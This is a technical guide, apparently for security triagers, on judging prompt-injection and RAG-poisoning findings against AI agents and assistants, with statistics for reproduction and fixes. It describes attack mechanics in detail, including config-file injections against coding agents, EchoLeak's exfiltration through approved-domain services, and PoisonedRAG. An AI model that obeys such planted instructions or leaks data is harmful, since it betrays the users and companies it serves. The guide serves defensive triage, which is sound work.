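### How much wording matters

Wording still affects current models. *AlienBench* (November 2026), a benchmark of the novelty of models' output, compared its standard prompt with five rewordings. Mistral Large 4, the most sensitive model, had a mean score of 5.16 with the standard prompt and between 5.27 and 7.97 with the rewordings. The effect isn't universal, since *When Protection Overrides Consequences* found no statistically reliable change in four models' answers to its 262 reworded questions.

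Part of the reported sensitivity to prompt wording comes from how answers are scored. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) asked seven models the same benchmark questions using 12 different prompt templates. On one set of multiple-choice questions, the standard deviation of Gemma 2's accuracy across templates was 0.28 with a rigid scoring method and 0.005 when another model judged the answers. The rigid method marked correct answers wrong when they were in an unexpected form.

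Human reviewers also checked a sample of these answers. For 73 per cent of the questions, the answers from all 12 templates were judged either all right or all wrong. Hua and colleagues take this as evidence of stability, which is fair for an average over a benchmark. But a finding is more like a single question, and for 27 per cent of the questions the verdict changed with the wording.

Older work made models look more fragile. Hua and colleagues cite research in which changing the answer labels from letters to numbers reversed the ranking of four models. In *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025), two 7-billion-parameter models, small by current standards, lost 6 to 10 percentage points of accuracy on paraphrased questions.

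Rewording an attack can make it more or less effective. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) tested harmful requests in 44 languages and found that paraphrases succeeded slightly but consistently more often than direct translations of the original wording. For the open model Olmo 3.1 32B, the success rate was 9.3 per cent for direct translations and 11.2 per cent for paraphrases, with paraphrases doing better in 43 of the 44 languages. In *Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration* (2025), by contrast, the unaltered template did best, at just over 12 per cent, and success fell as the changes became more drastic. Some changes converted the text into binary code or emoji, which can make an instruction hard for the model to follow. Testers should therefore report the number of failed variants separately for ordinary rewordings and encodings.

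Comparing results across languages requires a careful check of whether each attack succeeded. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026) tested one attack on payment agents in ten languages. It succeeded in every German, Spanish and Japanese trial, in 81 per cent of English ones and in 44 per cent of Russian ones. But the software that scored the responses relied on an English word list and tended to miss successes in other languages, so the Russian figure may be too low. Counting the payments or emails the agent sent would avoid this problem.

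### Carrier, task and context

Whether an injected instruction works can depend on where it is placed. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks on coding agents that automatically review pull requests in real GitHub workflows. An instruction in the pull request's description to reveal an API key failed in all five runs against each of three Gemini models. When the pull request added a configuration file containing the same instruction, the attack succeeded five times out of five. The agent's software loaded that file as guidance from the project's owner, although an outsider had written it.

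In *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2025) varied how an injection was delivered on copies of popular websites. An attack succeeded if the agent clicked a planted control. They paired 35 texts with either a button or a link and kept the user's task the same. GPT-OSS-120B clicked 46 per cent of the buttons and 6 per cent of the links, and two other models showed similar gaps. On a copy of LinkedIn, payloads in a profile's "About" section succeeded 52 per cent of the time, and those in a random post 4 per cent. The user wanted information that candidates put in their "About" section, so another position might have worked better with a different task.

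Mentioning the victim's task in the payload can also make an injection more likely to succeed. Korgul and colleagues changed at most a fifth of the text so that it referred to the task, and successes rose from 7 to 39 out of 210 on a calendar task and from 14 to 35 on a food-delivery task. They warn against generalising from two tasks, and the attack's success rate against one model fell slightly on the food-delivery task.

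*INFUSE* varied the task and found that injections succeeded in 19.6 per cent of runs on average, but in 51.6 per cent on a technical-writing task. Security-related tasks weren't consistently safer, and injections succeeded in 49.1 per cent of runs on one of them. If a reporter tested only one request, the success rate may be very different for other users' requests.

To vary the system prompt and context, *LLMail-Inject* tested attacks written for an email assistant on a coding agent that was analysing a file of emails. The unchanged attacks' success rate on GPT-4o fell from 58 to 37 per cent. When a model rewrote the attacks for new goals, 45 per cent deleted calendar entries and 28 per cent uploaded a file. The drop is substantial, but attacks that still work more than a third of the time in a different application don't depend on one system prompt.

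### Transfer between models

In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) reran 2,679 successful attacks from the hijacking competition that CAISI reported. They tried each attack on all 13 models in the competition and two others. The 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, succeeded 44 to 81 per cent of the time on the other models, depending on the model. None of the attacks that had worked on the open model Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. Participants could adapt a successful attack from one model to the next, which may have inflated the transfer rates.

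Korgul and colleagues found a similar asymmetry when they ran the same 630 attacks on six models. Of the 80 attacks that worked on GPT-5, 89 per cent also worked on DeepSeek-R1, but only 26 per cent of the 273 that worked on DeepSeek-R1 also worked on GPT-5. Part of this asymmetry is arithmetic, because both percentages are the same 71 attacks divided by different totals. The size of the overlap is more informative. Since 43 per cent of all the attacks worked on DeepSeek-R1, only about 35 of the 80 would have worked on it if the two models' weaknesses were unrelated.

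An attack is worth rerunning on the original model before a triager concludes that it doesn't transfer. Many of the competition's attacks failed when Dziemian and colleagues repeated them on the same model they had worked on before. If a payload fails in 50 per cent of runs on the old version and 70 per cent on the new one, most of its failures on the new version would be expected even without the update.

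Newer model versions are often more resistant to attack. The competition's attacks succeeded 45 per cent of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16 per cent on Gemini 3 Pro, but this exaggerates the improvement because some of the attacks were chosen for having beaten the older model. Isbarov and colleagues tested two configuration-file attacks on each model. Both worked on GPT-5 and neither worked on GPT-5.4, but both still worked on Gemini 3.1 Pro. They ran each attack five times and point out that an attack that failed every time could still have a true success rate as high as 43 per cent. An update can also make a model more vulnerable, as happened between the two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo that Evertz and colleagues tested.

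A model that resists one set of attacks may be vulnerable to another. Less than 5 per cent of AgentDojo's attacks succeeded against SecAlign, which Meta trained specifically to resist injection, but 32 per cent of the human-written attacks from *LLMail-Inject* did.

### What a brittle attack means

Developers can reasonably dismiss a finding because small changes stop it only if a real attacker would be limited to the versions that fail. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven web agents on 1,024 tasks. The original injections succeeded on 0.49 to 4.00 per cent of tasks. An automated attacker then had up to 64 attempts per task and could revise the injection after each failure. It succeeded on 31 per cent of tasks against Claude Sonnet 5, 65 per cent against GPT-5.5 and 79 to 95 per cent against the other five.

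Repetition accounts for some of that rise. If each attempt against Sonnet 5 independently had the original 2.05 per cent chance of success, at least one of 64 attempts would succeed on 73 per cent of tasks, so the experiment doesn't prove that revision helped against that model. For GPT-5.5, the same calculation gives at most 27 per cent, well below the measured 65 per cent, so the revisions must have mattered.

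The attacker also had a checker that confirmed each success, which an outsider attacking a stranger's assistant might not have. Success also depended heavily on the attacker's goal. Against Sonnet 5, attacks that only changed the agent's answer succeeded on 41 per cent of tasks, while attacks that changed something in an application, which is closer to sending a file, succeeded on 8 per cent.

The triager should ask whether the attacker could test variants beforehand on a similar set-up. If the attacker can open an account with the same assistant, the relevant success rate is that of the best variant. If the company's assistant has a private system prompt and unusual tools, success on the attacker's own copy is weaker evidence that the attack would work on the company's.

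A brittle result can also mean that the report leaves out a condition the attack depends on. In the split result, the four working variants might all name the file exactly, while the other six call it "the salary file" and the assistant fails to find it. The attack would then require the outsider to know the file's name. That condition belongs in the report, and it affects how many people could carry out the attack.

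Logs help find such conditions because they show where each failed run stopped. If the tester suspects a particular feature, the next step is to write new variants with and without it. When four of ten variants worked, an irrelevant feature shared by four of the ten has a 1 in 210 chance of matching exactly those that worked, but someone who checks dozens of features may well find one that matches by chance.

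The configuration-file attacks in *GitInject* show why it helps to vary where the injected text appears. A tester who tried only pull request descriptions would have seen the attack fail against most models. Moving the text to a configuration file showed that the attack depended on the agent's software trusting a file from an outsider, which is a more serious fault than susceptibility to a particular sentence.

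### Rules that require generality

Some bounty programmes pay only for attacks that work across many requests. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 for a single jailbreak prompt that got ChatGPT Agent to answer all ten of its biological and chemical safety questions from a clean chat. The first team to get all ten answered using several prompts would receive $10,000. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) reduced the number of questions to five and added that the prompt must not trigger moderation. OpenAI (2026) has since made this an ongoing private programme and raised the main reward to $50,000.

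Requiring a prompt to work on every question in a single pass is a demanding standard. A prompt that works on each question 90 per cent of the time, independently, would work on all five questions in 59 per cent of passes and on all ten in only 35 per cent.

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) pays up to $35,000 for a universal jailbreak, which it defines as a technique that reliably gets prohibited answers "regardless of the input prompt". A narrow jailbreak depends on the particular question or context. The programme concentrates on biological threats, and Anthropic has a different channel for reporting ordinary technical vulnerabilities.

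Both companies are testing a safeguard meant to block a whole category of information. Someone trying to make a biological weapon would need answers to many questions, so a trick that gets only one answer is a smaller failure. An outsider who wants one confidential file needs the injection to work only once. A triager who rejected the shared-document finding because the payload didn't work on other files would be applying a rule made for testing category-wide safeguards.

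### One issue or several

A reporter paid per finding has a reason to submit ten variants as ten reports. As with Thacker's email leaks, the number of issues depends on whether the variants share a cause and whether one fix would stop them all.

| What differs | Grouping | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The hidden line is in English or German | One issue | Approval of outgoing email would stop both |
| The line is in a document or an email | Usually one issue | Same reason, unless one carrier gets special trust |
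| The file leaves by email or in an image address | Two issues | Each route needs its own fix |
| The payload works on two model versions | One issue | The report should list both versions |

Similar wording is a poor basis for grouping findings. In the hijacking competition, 63 nearly identical attacks that presented the task as a simulation with a fake control panel worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. They may be one weakness for a company that trains models, but the companies that run the affected applications could each have a different permission to correct.

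A single attack can also have more than one cause. Isbarov and colleagues tried several defences against nine attacks that arrived through pull requests. A setting that keeps the workflow from leaving its GitHub credential on disk stopped three, all thefts of that credential. Removing Markdown files from the code given to the agent stopped six, all of which used configuration files. Either defence alone was enough to stop two of the thefts.

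Both thefts relied on a stored credential and a configuration file that the agent should not have trusted. A developer can fix each fault separately, so the triager should open two issues and attach both thefts to each. If the team fixed only the stored credential and closed the reports, an outsider could still add a configuration file with instructions to overlook a security flaw in the code under review.

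## Testing a RAG finding stage by stage

When an assistant searches a document collection to answer a question, an attack can fail before the model reads the payload. The system may not have stored the outsider's document yet, or the search may have ranked other passages higher. In the chat window, both failures look the same as a model reading the payload and ignoring it. A tester therefore has to check every stage between the outsider's document and the leak.

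### From document to prompt

A RAG system prepares its documents in advance by extracting their text, cutting it into short pieces called chunks, and storing the chunks in an index it can search quickly. *Confundo* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a study of attacks on realistic RAG systems, used chunks of 128 tokens, about a paragraph, because that size gave the most accurate answers on its test data. Chunking can split a payload, for example by putting the instruction to send a file in one chunk and the address in the next.

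Some systems match the words of a question against the words of each chunk. Others use embeddings, or combine the two methods. An embedding is a long list of numbers that a separate model calculates from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The system also calculates an embedding for the question and ranks the chunks by how close their embeddings are to it. It can therefore find a chunk about "annual leave" when the question is about "time off".

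The highest-ranked chunks go into the prompt with the question. The number of chunks is usually called K, and it was three in Hu and colleagues' main tests. Some systems have another model reorder the candidates before these chunks are chosen, a step called reranking. Only K chunks from the whole collection reach the prompt, so the test collection has to be of realistic size. If a tester's copy of the system holds only four chunks and K is five, every question will retrieve the payload.

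The system should also leave out chunks that the person asking is not allowed to read. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) lists this authorisation separately from controls on where documents come from. A company can have either without the other, so a tester has to check both who can add text and who can read it.

### What settles each stage

| Stage | What has to happen | Log or test that settles it |
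|---|---|---|
| Writing | The attacker gets text into a source that the system reads | Add a harmless document from an account with only the attacker's rights |
| Indexing | The system stores the text in its index | Look up the document's chunks and read the extracted text |
| Retrieval | The search returns the payload's chunk for a victim's question | The retrieval log, with the identifier and rank of each chunk |
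| Following | The model does what the payload asks | The output and attempted tool calls, in runs where the chunk reached the prompt |
| Exit | The effect leaves the system | The request at a test server, or the mail server's record |

Reporters often skip the first stage by loading the payload into the index from an administrator's account. That shows what would happen if an outsider could get text into the index, which may not be possible. It depends on the source being indexed. Anyone who knows an employee's address can send text to their mailbox, but a company wiki may accept edits only from staff.

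Indexing can fail for mundane reasons. Many systems update their index on a schedule, so a test five minutes after the upload may find nothing. Reading the stored chunks shows whether the payload was indexed and whether it was split.

Retrieval results depend mostly on the questions the tester asks. Someone who writes the planted document and the test question together will see almost perfect retrieval. Better questions come from the product's query log, or from a colleague who knows the employees' work but hasn't seen the payload. An outside tester without access to the retrieval log can add an invented fact to the planted document, such as a code name, and ask a question that only this fact answers. A correct answer shows that the system indexed the document and can retrieve it, though only for that question.

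To check whether retrieval is the only obstacle to the attack, the tester can put the chunk containing the payload directly into the prompt. If the model ignores the payload in each of 20 runs, better retrieval is unlikely to help the attacker much. If the model follows it, the tester still needs runs through the real search, because the prompt will then include other passages that may contradict the payload.

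If a filter blocks the exit, the tester should check whether the assistant has another way to send the data out.

### Multiplying the stages

Suppose the payload is already in the index. The search retrieves it for 30 per cent of plausible questions. The model follows it in 60 per cent of those cases, and the system allows the outward request in 90 per cent of the cases where the model follows it. The overall success rate is:

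P(leak) = P(retrieved) × P(followed, if retrieved) × P(allowed, if followed)

= 0.30 × 0.60 × 0.90 = 0.162, or about 16 per cent

Out of 1,000 questions, 300 retrieve the payload, 180 lead the model to follow it and 162 end in a leak. Each stage's rate is calculated only from the cases that passed the stage before, so the model follows the payload in 180 of 300 cases, or 60 per cent. A tester who used 18 per cent, the share of all 1,000 questions, would count the retrieval failures twice when multiplying the rates and get a leak rate of about 5 per cent instead of 16.2 per cent.

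Rates from separate experiments can mislead in the other direction. Suppose half the questions concern the outsider's project and half concern general matters. For project questions, the search retrieves the payload 50 per cent of the time, and the model follows it in 20 per cent of those cases. For general questions, the rates are 10 and 80 per cent. Multiplying the average retrieval rate (30 per cent) by the average rate at which the model follows a retrieved payload (50 per cent) gives 15 per cent. The true figure is 9 per cent, because most retrievals happen on project questions, where the model seldom follows the payload.

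Complete runs avoid this problem. If the tester asks 100 different questions and 16 end in a leak, the Wilson interval for the overall rate is about 10 to 24 per cent, and the logs from the same runs give the rate for each stage. The stage rates help the tester choose a repair. A new system prompt that cut the rate at which the model follows the injected instructions from 60 to 20 per cent would still leave a success rate of about 5 per cent, while blocking every outward route would reduce it to zero.

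The payload also stays in the index until someone removes it. If each question had an independent 16 per cent chance of causing a leak, an employee who asked ten questions would have an 83 per cent chance of causing at least one leak. Real questions aren't independent, since an employee who never asks about the document's subject may never retrieve it.

### Five findings that look alike

An employee asks the assistant about pay, and it responds with a list of colleagues' salaries. The reporter sends a screenshot and calls it a leak through prompt injection. Any of the situations in this table could produce the same screenshot.

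| What happened | Deciding test | Result that confirms it |
|---|---|---|
| The search returned a passage to a user not cleared for it | Ask again with no planted text in the index, then open the source as the same user | The assistant quotes the source, but the user cannot open it |
| The owner shared the document too widely | Open the document as the same user, without the assistant | It opens |
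| Planted text corrupted the answer | Remove the planted text and ask again | The false figures disappear |
| Planted text moved data out | Put a marker in a protected file and watch a test server | The marker arrives only when the planted text is present |
| The model invented the list | Look for the names and figures in the source documents and in everything else in the prompt | Nothing matches |

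The tester should first look for the source of the text, because there is no leak if the model made it up. The retrieval log usually narrows the search to a handful of chunks. Searching for the exact text isn't enough, since the assistant may have rounded figures or turned a table into sentences. The tester should also check the conversation, saved memory and system prompt.

If a real document contains the salaries, the tester tries to open it from the employee's account. If it opens because the owner shared it with the whole company, the assistant revealed the owner's mistake but gave the employee no new access. The company will want to correct the sharing setting and perhaps look for other files shared by mistake.

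If the user can't open the document directly, the assistant has an access-control bug that can be exploited without an injection. The index may contain everything that a powerful service account can read, with no filter for the person asking. It may also hold out-of-date permissions, so that an employee who lost access on Monday can still get passages on Friday. The tester should record both the document's current permissions and those stored with the chunk.

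The person who asks a question may be allowed to read a passage that some readers of the answer are not allowed to see. *Internal Note Leak From Gitlab Duo When Review Merge Request* (rogerace, 2025) describes a case in GitLab, a platform for storing and reviewing code. A project member asked GitLab's assistant, Duo, to review a proposed change in a public project, and Duo's published review could summarise internal notes that outsiders were not supposed to see. The reporter confirmed the leak by opening the page in a private browser window, but wasn't sure whether to blame GitLab or a careless user. No attacker took part, and nobody planted any text. A member who asks for a review hasn't asked to publish the internal notes, so there is a good case that the product is at fault unless GitLab had clearly warned users.

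Planted text can corrupt an answer without giving the model instructions. A false salary table in a convincing document may be enough, and a tester looking only for commands would miss it. The tester needs the server log to find out whether data also left the system, because the employee may see the same answer either way.

### EchoLeak

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers questions from a company's email, files and chats. The security firm Aim Labs found it, and *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) gives the researchers' account. An outsider could send one email to an employee. If Copilot retrieved that email when the employee later asked a question, Copilot could send company data to the outsider's server without the employee clicking anything.

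Anyone could plant an injection by emailing the employee. Microsoft ran classifiers to stop injections from reaching the model, but they did not block this email because it never mentioned an AI and read like instructions to its human recipient.

To get their email retrieved, Aim Labs made it long, with sections on common workplace subjects such as staff onboarding and leave, and repeated the instructions in each section. They expected the system to divide the email into many chunks, each close to different questions. Ravia admits they didn't know which embedding model Copilot used or whether its search worked this way. He reports that Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various topics, but doesn't say how often.

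The attacker then used the email to request the most sensitive information in the model's context. Ravia considers this the central fault and calls it an "LLM Scope Violation", meaning that untrusted text makes the model use trusted data without the user's consent. The attacker could take anything in the context, including the chat history and the files Copilot had retrieved for the question, but not files that never reached it. What they could take therefore depended partly on what the employee asked.

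Getting the data out took the most work. Copilot removed links to outside sites from its answers, but missed some less common ways of writing them. An image linked in one of these ways would have loaded automatically, but the browser accepted images only from approved domains. Aim Labs therefore looked for services on those domains that would fetch an outside address on request. The first one they found, in SharePoint, worked only if the employee had accepted an invitation from the attacker, but a second, in Teams, didn't require this. A triager who had stopped at the SharePoint version would have recorded that the attack needed considerable help from the victim.

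Aim Labs also got Copilot to leave the email out of the sources it cited. The citations in an answer are therefore not a reliable substitute for a retrieval log.

Microsoft's much shorter published account, its entry in GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), describes "Ai command injection" that let an unauthorised attacker disclose information over a network. Microsoft filed the flaw under CWE-74, a general entry for injection, rather than CWE-1427, so anyone counting prompt injections by CWE-1427 alone would miss it. Microsoft scored the flaw 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5 because it counted no effect beyond the vulnerable component and no harm to integrity.

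Aim Labs contacted Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft finished the patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft Copilot targeted in first “zero-click” attack on an AI agent*, so customers had nothing to install. Ravia writes that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected.

Microsoft's record and patch show that the flaw was real. Ravia's larger claims call for more caution, partly because Aim Labs sold protection against such attacks. He calls EchoLeak the first practical attack of its kind, while Willison, in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, describes it as an extended variant of a data theft attack already seen in a dozen products. The term "zero-click" also omits that the employee had to ask Copilot a question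 that retrieved the email. Ravia gives no success rates, so readers can't tell from his account how often an email would have led to a leak.

### CVE-2024-3303

An earlier flaw in GitLab's Duo Chat required more action from the victim, but its report gives a rough success rate for the attack. In March 2024, the bounty hunter joaxcar (2024) showed in *Prompt injection in combination with markdown links in Duo Chat* that an outsider could plant instructions in a comment on a public issue. When a project member asked Duo about that issue, the assistant could reply with a harmless-looking link that, when clicked, sent private text to the outsider's website.

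The first of two demonstrations took a token from an internal comment on the same issue. In the second, the planted text got Duo to read a private issue in another project and put its contents in the link. The victim had to ask two questions for that version to work. Both demonstrations pass the permission comparison because the outsider had no access to the private text beforehand.

In the first demonstration, the victim gave Duo the address of the issue, so retrieval by similarity played no part. The retrieval factor becomes the chance that a member asks Duo about that particular issue, which could be high for a busy issue and close to zero for one that nobody reads. The exit stage also has to include a click.

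The injections worked "like 1 of 3 times", and in the reproduction steps the tester clears the chat and starts again until the malicious link appears. One in three is only the chance that the link appears. If half the members who saw it clicked, the attack would succeed for about one in six of those who asked.

The report considers the injection hard to prevent and treats it separately from Duo's ability to create links to any site. It suggests showing links as plain text, allowing only approved domains, or warning users before they leave GitLab. Each fix would apply at the exit stage, regardless of what the planted comment contained.

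GitLab (2025) released the fix on 12 February 2025, almost eleven months after the report, and rated the flaw medium (6.4 out of 10). The CVE record, MITRE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting in GitLab* (2025), lists high attack complexity and required user interaction, which matches joaxcar's evidence. A similar problem later turned up in Duo's code review. eSecurity Planet's *Multiple GitLab Vulnerabilities Allow Prompt Injection and Data Theft* says that in versions 17.9 and later, hidden comments could make the code review reveal private issues.

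### PoisonedRAG

Research on planted text in RAG has mostly concerned corrupted answers rather than theft. The best-known early study is *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024). The attacker picks a question and a false answer, then adds a few texts to the collection so that the system gives that answer. In the paper's main example, the attacker wants the system to name Tim Cook as the head of OpenAI.

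Zou and colleagues derived two conditions for a successful attack. The search must retrieve the planted text for the question, and the text must lead the model to the false answer once it is in the prompt. They wrote each text in two parts, one to get the text retrieved and the other to state the falsehood.

The researchers tested 100 questions on each of three collections and planted five texts per question. With Google's PaLM 2 as the model, the attack succeeded on 97 per cent of the questions for Natural Questions, a collection of about 2.7 million passages from Wikipedia, and on 99 and 91 per cent for the other two collections. An attack counted as successful if the model's response contained the false answer. When the researchers checked the responses themselves, the rates were similar.

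Their comparison with simpler attacks shows why a tester should measure retrieval and following separately. These are the results on Natural Questions.

| What the five planted texts contained | Planted texts retrieved | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question | 100% | 3% |
| Text optimised against the model, ignoring the search | 0% | 2% |
| Only the false statement | 48% | 69% |
| An instruction to give the false answer to that question | 73% | 62% |
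| The question and the false statement | 96% | 97% |

In the table, the first two attacks failed almost completely, but for opposite reasons. The search retrieved the instruction more often than the bare false statement, yet the instruction succeeded slightly less often. At least with these older models, a planted false statement could work as well as an injected instruction.

The 97 per cent success rate depends on a set-up that is favourable to the attacker. The attacker planted five passages per question and the system retrieved five, so on average 4.8 of the passages in the prompt came from the attacker, and the model had little correct text to compare them with. Success fell when Zou and colleagues retrieved more than five passages. It also fell to between 52 and 72 per cent, depending on the collection, against an agent that could run several searches.

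### Whether poisoning works under realistic conditions

Later studies made the attacker's task harder. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) allowed only one planted text per question. Hu and colleagues did the same and also put the planted texts through ordinary chunking. On questions about the Harry Potter books, their own method, which they had trained to work even when the texts were split, succeeded 88 per cent of the time. The best of four earlier attacks succeeded 54 per cent of the time.

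Length probably explains part of that gap. The planted texts of the best earlier attack averaged 115 words, which is usually more than 128 tokens, so the system would have split most of them. Hu and colleagues' texts averaged 31 words. A triager should check the chunk size before concluding from one failed test that a system is safe.

An attack's success also depends on how users word their questions. In Hu and colleagues' tests, paraphrasing the question cut the earlier attacks' success by a further 40 to 50 per cent, but their own attack's by only 7. Zou and colleagues had found much smaller losses for PoisonedRAG, whose success rate fell from 97 to 87 per cent on Natural Questions. They had planted five texts per question rather than one, which gave the search more chances to find at least some.

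Many published attacks assume that the attacker knows the question. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* classifies 31 of 64 attack papers as targeting unknown future questions or records that the attacker explores during the attack; PoisonedRAG is among the other 33. Assuming a known question is reasonable when many people ask it in nearly the same words, such as a request for a company's support number, but much less reasonable for what one employee will ask an internal assistant next week.

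The system prompt can matter even more than the wording. *DisarmRAG* (Dai, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested five earlier attack methods and found that average success fell from 82.3 to 22.3 per cent under commonly used system prompts, which included instructions to check the retrieved text for errors and to use real-world knowledge. The model often rejected the false text even when the search had retrieved it.

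That drop may not carry over to a company's private documents. The test questions came from Natural Questions, and a model has often learned the answers to such general questions in training. This can help it reject a false claim about who runs OpenAI, but not a forged invoice, because its training didn't include the supplier's bank details. To test how well the system prompt protects a company, a tester needs false statements about facts that only the company's own documents contain.

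Hu et al. and Dai et al. were each introducing stronger attacks, so they had a reason to show the earlier ones failing. But the weaknesses they describe follow from how the systems work, and a tester can check for each one. The choice of model also affects the result. *Architecture Matters* (2026) summarises a benchmark of 13 attacks and 7 defences in which planted texts still worked on more advanced RAG designs, but systems built on Claude were markedly more resistant than others.

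Most of these studies assume the attacker has write access. *RAG Security and Privacy* (2025) defines poisoning as adding crafted documents that the system retrieves for particular trigger questions, so its definition presupposes that access. *InceptionRAG* (2026) assumes a collection built from public websites or community-maintained pages. *ToxicRAG* (2026) lets the attacker add one document per question and leaves open whether any particular deployment would allow it.

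For public sources, the assumption is often fair. Zou and colleagues cite an estimate that attackers could maliciously edit at least 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia's documents. But other people can plant text there too. According to benchmark studies cited in *Needle-in-RAG* (2026), success rates for a single attacker can mislead when several attackers compete for the same few places in the prompt.

For a company's private collection, a published success rate measures only what happens once the text is in the index. The triager still has to find out which sources feed that index and who can write to each. Outsiders without an account can add text through support tickets, uploaded CVs and incoming email, but not through a policy manual that two people can edit. If the reporter used an administrator's account to plant the document in that manual, the triager should ask them to repeat the test through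 a source that outsiders can write to.

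## Failed reproductions and checks after a fix

A triager may run a real attack ten times and see it fail every time. Whether that casts doubt on the report depends on how often the attack worked for the reporter.

### Comparing two sets of runs

If the file reached the outsider in 2 of the reporter's 10 runs, the best estimate of the success rate is 20 per cent. An attack with that rate has about an 11 per cent chance (0.8^10) of failing ten times in a row, so a triager's 0 of 10 would not be very surprising. Fisher's exact test comparing the two results gives p = 0.47, so they are consistent with the same success rate.

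The triager may need many more runs to tell whether the attack works. Fourteen failures in a row would be unlikely if it worked 20 per cent of the time, but the reporter's 2 successes in 10 runs don't establish that rate. The Wilson interval is 6 to 51 per cent, and at 6 per cent a triager would need about 50 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the attack work at least once.

If a reporter gets 8 successes in 10 runs and a triager gets none in 10, something about the two sets of runs almost certainly differs, because one shared success rate would almost never produce such a split (Fisher's test, p = 0.0007). With ten runs each, the evidence for a difference is reasonable from about 5 successes against none (p = 0.03) and less clear at 4 against none (p = 0.09). These figures assume that the reporter counted every run rather than picking the best ten.

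A real difference between the reporter's and the triager's results doesn't show who is right. The reporter may have a setting that few customers use, or the triager may be testing an already fixed version of the product.

### Finding the difference

The triager should start with the checks that need no new runs or only a few.

| Order | What may differ | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Scoring or delivery | Score both sets of logs by the same success check, and confirm that the payload was in the triager's prompt |
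| 2 | A change already deployed | Ask the reporter to repeat the attack now, and compare the dates with the release log |
| 3 | Model version | Compare the model identifiers logged for each run |
| 4 | Account | Compare permissions, connected tools, confirmation settings and saved memory |
| 5 | Index | For a RAG system, look for the payload's chunk in both retrieval logs |
| 6 | Region | Compare the server locations, then run the attack from the reporter's region |

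The reporter's repeat attempt is the most useful of these because it narrows down the possible explanations. If the attack now fails for the reporter too, something has probably changed since the report, such as the model, a filter or the list of approved domains. If it works for the reporter but fails for the triager on the same day, a difference between their set-ups is more likely. Testing from another region comes last because the triager may have to arrange a server or a colleague abroad.

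A difference found in the records is only a possible cause of the failed reproduction. To test it, the triager copies that one setting from the reporter, runs the attack, and then changes the setting back. This takes few runs when the original attack was reliable. An attack that works 80 per cent of the time fails three times in a row less than 1 per cent of the time, so three failures are usually enough to move on to the next setting.

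### Closing, holding and reopening

A triager can close a report as not reproduced when their configuration matches the reporter's, the payload reached the model, and enough runs failed to make the reported success rate implausible. The closing note should give the number of runs and the configuration, for example "no success in 40 runs on this model version with this type of account".

If a server recorded a successful attack and control runs linked it to the payload, further failed reproductions don't disprove it. The triager should keep such a report open and mark it as rare or unexplained.

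The triager should put a report on hold when a missing fact, such as the reporter's account settings or the result of the repeat attempt, could change the outcome. The triager should name the missing fact and set a date for deciding even if it is still missing.

If a deployed change has stopped the attack, the report was still valid when it arrived. The triager needs to find out which change was responsible before closing the report as fixed, because the attack's wording may just happen not to work on a new model while the assistant still has the permission that the attack used. Good reasons to reopen a closed report include a new log of a successful run, a working variant, a rolled-back fix, and a model update after which the old payload works again.

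### What zero successes can rule out

A run of failures puts an upper limit on the success rate. The 95 per cent upper bound is the rate p at which (1 − p)^n, the chance that n independent runs all fail, drops to 5 per cent:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For more than about 20 runs, this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Runs without a success | 95% upper bound |
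|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 40 | 7% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | just under 1% |

(The Wilson interval for 0 of 40 ends slightly higher, at about 9 per cent, because it allows for error in both directions.)

An attack may still be practical even if the upper bound on its success rate is low. If an outsider can make 1,000 independent tries, the attack is more likely than not to succeed at least once unless its success rate is below about 0.07 per cent. A tester would need about 4,300 runs without a success to show that the rate is that low, and few triage teams could do that many for one report.

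### Zero successes in 720 attempts

The most prominent test of 2026 in which no attack succeeded was of Claude Code's auto mode, where automated checks replace most of the user's confirmations. Anthropic commissioned a testing company, Trajectory Labs, to try 72 indirect injection scenarios ten times each. Outside the test, a successful attack could have led to fraud or the theft of data or login details. Anthropic had not seen the scenarios, and the attackers had optimised the payloads against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 5.

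If the 720 attempts were independent, the upper bound is about 0.4 per cent. If all ten attempts at a scenario were bound to end the same way, there are effectively only 72 observations, and the bound is about 4 per cent. The right figure is probably somewhere between, but we can't estimate how alike the attempts were because they all had the same result. One reason to take the higher bound seriously is the computer-use test in the Opus 5 system card, where all the successes with extended thinking and no safeguards came from a single scenario out of 14.

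Even the 4 per cent figure assumes that ten attempts are enough to expose a weak scenario. If 7.5 per cent of attempts succeed, as in the weak scenario in that computer-use test, ten attempts would all fail 46 per cent of the time. Allowing for this, up to about one scenario in 13 could be that weak, and there would still be a 5 per cent chance that all 720 attempts would fail.

The attacks succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, the company's coding agent, in 5.83 per cent of attempts with automatic review and 19.03 per cent with full access. This matters because a success rate of zero elsewhere would mean little if the payloads were broken. Anthropic notes that OpenAI had since released a new version of the review feature, which could change its result.

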